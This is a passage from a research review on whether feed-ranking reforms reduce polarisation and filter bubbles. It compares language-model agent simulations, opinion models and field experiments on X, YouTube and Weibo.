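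The bridging feed ranked posts by how much empathy and reasoning they contained, using scores from Perspective API, Google's tool for rating comments. It was the only reform to weaken the link between partisanship and engagement substantially. It also reduced segregation the most, from -0.84 to -0.74, meaning that ties between parties rose from about 8% to 13% of all ties. This reduction could be due to chance, because one of the five runs without any reform also scored -0.74. Attention became slightly more concentrated under the bridging feed, since a small set of high-scoring posts got most of the visibility. Agents also followed fewer accounts.

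Hiding follower and repost counts made agents repost and follow more, apparently because they had used the counts to judge who was worth following. Neither this nor hiding biographies changed segregation, inequality or the advantage of partisans much.

### What the platform simulation leaves open

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the three problems arise even without recommendation algorithms, because emotional reposting determines who becomes visible and gains followers. Their base platform doesn't fully support this, because it chose half the posts in every timeline for their popularity. In the chronological version, which is a fairer test, segregation and the link with partisanship persisted, which fits their conclusion. But inequality fell sharply, which suggests that popularity ranking had caused much of it.

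The simulation also measures who follows and reposts whom, not whether opinions or hostility change. It would therefore show no effect from a reform that made people understand their opponents better, or made them angrier, without changing whom they follow or repost.

The agents may be a larger problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed the use of language models in agent-based modelling and concluded that the models promise more realism but revive old doubts about how well simulations match reality. In their own simulations, they found the same patterns when they ran the base platform with two other language models, but their main comparison of reforms used GPT-4o-mini.

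Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much such choices matter. They simulated 100 agents with fixed political positions on a fixed network for 15 rounds and ran each version 30 times with each of four language models. In one test they rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points into prose, and in another they changed the number of recommended posts in the feed. They measured stance assortativity, which rises towards 1 as agents interact more with those who share their position.

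| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose instead of bullet points | 0.194 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Different number of recommended posts | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

With GPT-5.2, the persona's layout had a far larger effect than the feed, but with Claude Haiku the layout had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.2 and changed the layout along with the feed would have wrongly attributed a large effect to the feed. How often agents were active also mattered more than the size of the feed, shifting the measure by 0.07 to 0.11 with every model.

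Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that stronger claims from simulations need stricter robustness checks. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs few checks, while one that recommends a policy or platform change needs the most, because readers may take its results as forecasts. By that standard, the six reforms are hypotheses to test on people, which is close to how Larooij and Törnberg describe their own findings.

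### Position in the feed

A later simulation suggests that where a post appears can matter more than how many posts a platform adds. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 language-model agents a feed of 40 real tweets in each of 20 rounds. They aimed to increase engagement with reliable news, and measured that rather than polarisation. In each feed they replaced two or four random posts with news, placed two news posts first and third, or showed two news posts as if celebrities had written them.

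| Feed | News engagements per round | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

The same two posts drew about seven times as much engagement near the top as in random positions. Li and colleagues compared the conditions that only added news with a field experiment on people, and found effects in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. That comparison didn't cover position, and some of the position effect may come from how language models handle long lists, since each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt and made all its decisions at once. It is also hard to imagine a real platform using the celebrity version, which would attribute posts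 to people who never wrote them.

If position matters this much to real users, scattering a few bridging or opposing posts through a feed may do little to reduce polarisation, even if the same posts would have worked at the top. Larooij and Törnberg's reforms changed which posts agents saw. Repeating their simulations with the chosen posts moved to the top would show whether the weak results came from the content or from its placement.

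The table below compares the main changes. The measures differ from row to row, so the sizes of the effects don't form a ranking.

| Change | Model | Effect | Cost or side effect | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise concentrated tie weights | Friedkin-Johnsen with a platform that minimises disagreement (Chitra and Musco) | Variance rises by at most 4%, instead of more than 4,000% | Up to 5% more disagreement | Users move towards every contact |
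| Show posts just inside the bound | Triple-filter agents with a collaborative filter (Fuckner and colleagues) | More varied content, no figures | The platform can steer users in any direction | The platform knows each user's bound |
| Balance positive and negative posts | Program between recommender and user (Wang and colleagues) | More diverse recommendations | Extra posts that users may reject | Sentiment reflects position, and users trust the other side |
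| Remove the news filter | Catalan identity model (Chueca Del Cerro) | Gini coefficient of opinions falls from 0.21 to 0.11 | Less relevant feeds | News influences agents as much as friends do |
| Random nudges | Opinion models that form echo chambers | Camps merge, even at a nudge probability of 0.01 | The population may unite at an extreme | Users respond to distant opinions |
| Chronological order | Language-model platform (Larooij and Törnberg) | Gini coefficient of followers falls from 0.83 to 0.51, no less segregation | Stronger link between partisanship and reach | Agents react to posts as people do |
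| Boost posts from the other party | Same platform | Almost none | More opposing posts with no gain | Same |
| Boost bridging posts | Same platform | E-I index moves from -0.84 to -0.74 | Attention slightly more concentrated | Same, and the scores identify constructive posts |
| Hide counts or biographies | Same platform | Almost none | More reposting when counts are hidden | Same |
| Put news at the top of the feed | 13,835 language-model agents (Li and colleagues) | News rises from 1% to 41% of actions, polarisation not measured | Displaces the posts at the top | Language models respond to position as people do |

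## Do the models' predictions hold for real users?

In experiments, changing people's feeds reliably changed what they saw. Sometimes it also shifted their opinions or their feelings about the other party, but by far less than in most simulations. No experiment has split a population into two camps. The experiments were short, though, and researchers have found that the feed on Twitter, now X, doesn't work like the recommenders in most models.

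### Feeds that match people's politics

*Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025) tried working news recommenders on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. The recommenders chose items according to each user's political orientation and interest in politics. In both countries, a recommender biased towards users' own preferences increased ideological polarisation among political moderates, but the study found no such pattern for affective polarisation. In the models, too, moderates have the most room to move, since an agent near the end of the opinion scale can't go much further.

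*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues ran with 8,883 Americans on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. With the slanted recommender, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, and with the balanced one, two did. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately after.

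The recommender changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with the slanted version, and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. Opinions, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly moved. In the third experiment, the slanted version moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Nearly all the other effects on opinions, trust in the media and affective polarisation were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 in opinion. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw increasingly extreme videos, to imitate a "rabbit hole", and the overall conclusion was the same.

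The videos themselves did persuade people. Whether a moderate started with a liberal or a conservative video made a difference two or three times as large as the smallest effect the experiments could detect. The recommender probably had less effect because it changed little of what people watched. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and half of one video. If replacing one video with one from the other side moves someone by 0.06, the recommender would move them by only 0.01 to 0.03. In most of the models, by contrast, agents read everything the recommender supplies, so a slanted feed has its full effect on them.

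Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known earlier tests on those platforms during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a chronological feed lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content that users saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a smaller audit of Twitter, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), participants spent a week on the algorithmic timeline and a week on the chronological one. Their attitudes also changed less than their behaviour.

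### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching an algorithm off tests something different from switching it on, because people may have followed accounts that the algorithm showed them, and those accounts stay in the feed after it is switched off.

In the summer of 2023, researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers for opinions mean a shift in the conservative direction, or towards Russia's position on Ukraine.

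| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | -0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching off are. Too few participants can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, because that half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

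The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than in a chronological feed, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

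This asymmetry supports models in which a recommender changes the network as well as the feed. In a model with fixed ties, removing the recommender restores the old feed, so opinions should drift back at least part of the way. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen's agents follow accounts whose posts are recommended to them, and would keep those new sources after the recommender was removed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

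The shift was also in one direction, and such a shift leaves variance unchanged if everyone moves equally. But this one seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the parties moved apart on these issues without becoming more hostile to each other.

### What the ranking on X selects

Most simulated recommenders favour posts or people similar to the user. Twitter's favoured posts likely to get engagement, which researchers have found gives a different mix. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes the company's own long-running experiment, in which nearly two million daily active accounts kept a chronological feed for comparison. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and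 the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side. Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but were less likely to prefer its political posts.

In August 2026, Gault (2026) reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that X learns what its users hate and shows them more of it. The story is based on *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and collected their feeds through a browser extension. A language model then identified the values each post expressed.

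Epstein and colleagues compared how each user ranked the values with how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match, and -1 that one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts people chose to follow fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the algorithm's promotion of those posts had a correlation of -0.15. This correlation was much more negative for Democrats (-0.23) than for Republicans (-0.04). A second, preregistered study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (-0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

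Epstein and colleagues think replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost posts that fit their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction were weighted as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. An algorithm that learns from angry replies would then show people more posts like the ones that provoked them.

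The study was observational, and its data on individual reactions came from only 149 people, so it doesn't prove that this loop exists. Epstein told Gault that he didn't want to speculate on why Democrats were more affected. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with it.

These results fit poorly with models such as Chitra and Musco's, in which the platform hides disagreement because users dislike it. They fit better with models such as Coscia and Rossi's, in which users keep seeing posts far from their own views. The fit is loose, however, because values are not the same as positions on an issue, and two people who both value tradition may vote differently.

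Stanford's account of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), mentions a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the values users say they hold. Epstein concedes that the extension could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. A platform that ranked posts by users' stated values instead of engagement might end up with the filter bubble that Pariser described.

### Fewer hostile posts

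Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much hostility people saw, rather than how far posts were from their own opinions. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that re-sorted their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

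After three days with no changes, the extension altered participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated supporters of the other party on the usual feeling thermometer, where higher scores are warmer.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
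|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | -91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth, survey after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | -2.5 (-4.8 to -0.2) |
| Change in warmth, questions in the feed | +3.2 | -2.6 |
| Change in anger, questions in the feed | -5.1 | +5.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts with three years or more of rising hostility among Americans, which implies that warmth has been falling by only about 0.7 degrees a year. They surveyed people the day after the experiment, when the effects on anger and sadness had already gone, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

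If warmth responded in proportion to exposure, a 23% increase would have produced about a quarter of the effect of a 91% cut, or 0.5 degrees, but the measured effects were about equal. Perhaps the first few hostile posts cause most of the loss of warmth, or perhaps the added posts did more harm because they came from the user's own side. The similar effects could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the second experiment includes a fall of 0.5 degrees.

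The basic update rules ignore a post's tone, so they can't represent this experiment. In Bainbridge and colleagues' model, agents who saw less abuse spoke up more, and toxicity rebounded. Piccardi and colleagues saw no significant rise in posts or replies, but they changed the feeds of only a few hundred people for a week, which is probably too small a test to reveal a platform-wide rebound. Reposts, likes and time on X didn't change significantly either, which is encouraging for a platform that worries about losing engagement, although a larger study might detect a small drop.

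### Opposing views

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from a 2018 experiment in which Chris Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted messages from the other side of politics. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Piccardi and colleagues note that large field experiments with out-party content have found both a decrease and an increase in polarisation. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges got people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

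The German news experiment suggests that results differ partly because people differ in how extreme their views already are. Compared with a random selection of news, a politically balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views. A model in which repulsion begins at a fixed distance gives a similar pattern. If that distance is 80% of the opinion scale, as Keijzer, Mäs and Flache estimate, then on a scale from -1 to +1 no post is far enough from a neutral agent to repel it, while an agent at +1 moves away from every post below -0.6.

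The match is only suggestive, because that estimate was uncertain and concerns opinions, while the German result concerns hostility. The study also reports the pattern for Germany but not for the United States. Still, an experiment that averages over moderates and extremists could easily find no effect if the two groups reacted in opposite directions.

### Automated accounts inside a real network

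Min, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks*, tested whether bubbles form from users' choices alone. They ran 128 bots on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and the bots received about 1.3 million messages between March and September 2018. The bots behaved like the agents in a simulation but followed real people.

1. Each bot started by following two or three accounts that mostly posted about entertainment or about science and technology.
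2. Every two to four hours, it looked at the 50 latest messages from the accounts it followed, in chronological order.
3. It picked the messages on its topic. Software sorted them, and at least three people checked the result.
4. If any of these were reposts, it followed the source of one of them.
5. It stopped when it was following 150 accounts.

A comparison group started with the same accounts but chose which reposts to follow up without considering their topic. Min and colleagues deliberately left out Weibo's own ranking to isolate the effect of users' choices.

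| | Entertainment | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages on the topic at the start | 77% | 50% |
| Share at the end, compared with random choice | 64% against 19% | About the same as random choice |
| Accounts followed that shared the topic | 85% | 35% |
| The same, with random choice | 15% | 15% |

The entertainment bots ended up in a bubble even without a recommender, as the agents in several models do. The science bots didn't, even though they followed the same rule. People who repost science news on Weibo often post about other things too, so following them brings in a wider mix of topics. A model that gives every topic the same rules would miss this difference.

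Min and colleagues also compared the networks of accounts that the bots had built. Clustering, the likelihood that two accounts followed by the same person are linked to each other, was 35% higher in the science networks, although the science bots had more varied feeds. The entertainment bubble was closer to a star, in which many accounts follow a few central ones that don't follow them back. Zhao and colleagues treated closed triads, or triangles of linked accounts, as the smallest unit of an echo chamber, but counting triangles here would have wrongly picked out the science group. However, the Weibo study concerns topics, not opinions, and its bots could not change their tastes.

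### Why short experiments and long simulations can both be right

Suppose a filtered feed would eventually move someone by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they move 0.5% of the remaining distance each week. They will have moved 0.0025 after one week, 0.017 after seven, 0.11 after a year and 0.36 after five years. An experiment that can only detect shifts of 0.02 or more would miss the effect after seven weeks, even though the long-run effect is large.

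One could use this argument to excuse any null result. Liu and colleagues answer it by reviewing ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal that published theirs. The typical participant saw the material for 101 seconds, and many of these experiments still found strong effects, so 23 minutes is long by comparison. Repeated exposure may also have less effect than the example assumes, as it did in Takács and colleagues' second experiment. Seven weeks on X's algorithm did shift opinions, so some effects don't take years to appear.

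Experiments also change the feeds of a few people while everyone around them keeps theirs. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that the control group in a social network is never isolated, because its members see and respond to what the treated group does. This violates the usual assumption in estimating causal effects that treating one person doesn't change the outcome for another.

For example, suppose a calmer feed makes a person 1 degree warmer towards the other party, and each person also picks up half of the average change among their friends. If a platform changes one person's feed, that person warms by 1 degree. If it changes everyone's, they all warm by 2 degrees, 1 from the feed and 1 through friends. If it changes a random half, those with the new feed warm by 1.5 degrees and the others by 0.5, so researchers measure a difference of 1. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show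 that changing everyone's feed would have twice that effect. Experiments also miss any effect on the supply of posts, as Clementson argues.

An experiment on a few people can overstate or understate the benefit of changing the whole platform. It would overstate the benefit if people who see fewer hostile posts provoke more hostility from others, as in Bainbridge and colleagues' model.

Experiments and models also often measure different things. Most of the models track opinions, while many experiments focus on hostility.

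| Experiment | What changed | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* | News biased towards the user's side | Moderates polarised | No such pattern |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of like-minded video suggestions | Two small shifts, otherwise none | No clear effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No effect |
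| Piccardi and colleagues | Amount of hostile political posts | Not a main outcome | 2.1 warmer or 2.5 colder |

Changing the political slant of content mostly shifted opinions, if it shifted anything, while changing its hostility shifted feelings. The German balanced recommender is an exception. A survey that finds no change in hostile feelings therefore doesn't refute a model that predicts opinions will move apart. Likewise, Piccardi and colleagues' result doesn't support a model in which showing people more moderate positions brings opinions together.

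### Fitting a model to data

Researchers calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce recorded behaviour. Testing it requires separate data, ideally the outcome of a real change to a platform. Most filter-bubble models have been neither calibrated nor tested in this way. Sasahara and colleagues, Coscia and Rossi, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues all fitted models to Twitter data, but none of them compared a simulated change to the platform with a real one.

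Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, go further than most. They used retweets from the Italian public debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022 and divided accounts into "leaders" (politicians and news outlets) and the users who retweeted them. Their model works in three steps for each month.

1. It estimates how many posts each user saw from how much they retweeted in the previous month.
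2. A recommender divides these views among the leaders. It favours leaders whom similar users retweet and leaders who post often.
3. The user retweets a viewed post with a probability that depends on how often they retweeted that leader in the previous month.

Six parameters control these steps, and Pisani and colleagues set them separately for each month to match the predicted retweets to the real ones as closely as possible. Their main check was to compare the model with a simple baseline, which predicts that everyone will retweet exactly as they did the month before. The model did better in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Italy and people's habits changed suddenly.

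This is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers fitted the model's six parameters to the same month they tested it on, while the rival model had no parameters to fit. The fitted values stayed fairly stable over five years, which suggests that parameters from one year might predict the next, but the researchers don't report that test.

They also compared the simulated debate with the real one on properties they hadn't fitted directly. Across months, the simulated and real values had a correlation of 0.86 for average retweets per user, 0.85 for how evenly users spread their attention over leaders, and 0.61 for segregation, measured by how sharply the leaders fall into groups that share an audience. The simulated debate was consistently somewhat more segregated than the real one, probably because users in the model never retweet a leader they didn't retweet the month before, so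 they can only lose connections.

Experiments on people can also supply parameters for the models. A review of experiments found that reminders about accuracy reduced people's intention to share misinformation by about 10%. Pisani and colleagues therefore adjusted the parameter for the third step until the average chance of retweeting an untrustworthy source fell by a tenth. They did the same for prebunking videos, using an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 44%. In the model, both measures slightly reduced retweeting and left segregation unchanged.

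This method has to assume that an effect carries over from one setting to another. The videos ran on YouTube, but the model applies their effect to Twitter for a month. The review measured what people said they would share, but the model requires data on what they actually share.

The simulated chronological feed showed users only leaders they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those leaders posted. Segregation fell in every run when all users had this feed, and in 86% of runs when only a tenth of users did. Users retweeted about 1.5 fewer posts a month. Engagement also fell in the field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. Those experiments can't be used to test the predicted fall in segregation, because they measured individuals' attitudes and behaviour, not who shared an audience with whom.

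The model also restarts each month from what users really did the month before, so the effects of a new feed never build up. It can't simulate users gradually following new accounts, which Gauthier and colleagues found to matter on X. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, which ran for much longer and let agents choose whom to follow, a chronological feed didn't reduce segregation. They measured the share of ties between parties, while Pisani and colleagues measured shared audiences, so both results could be correct. To find out, an experiment would have to give a whole community the chronological feed and record its network before and after.
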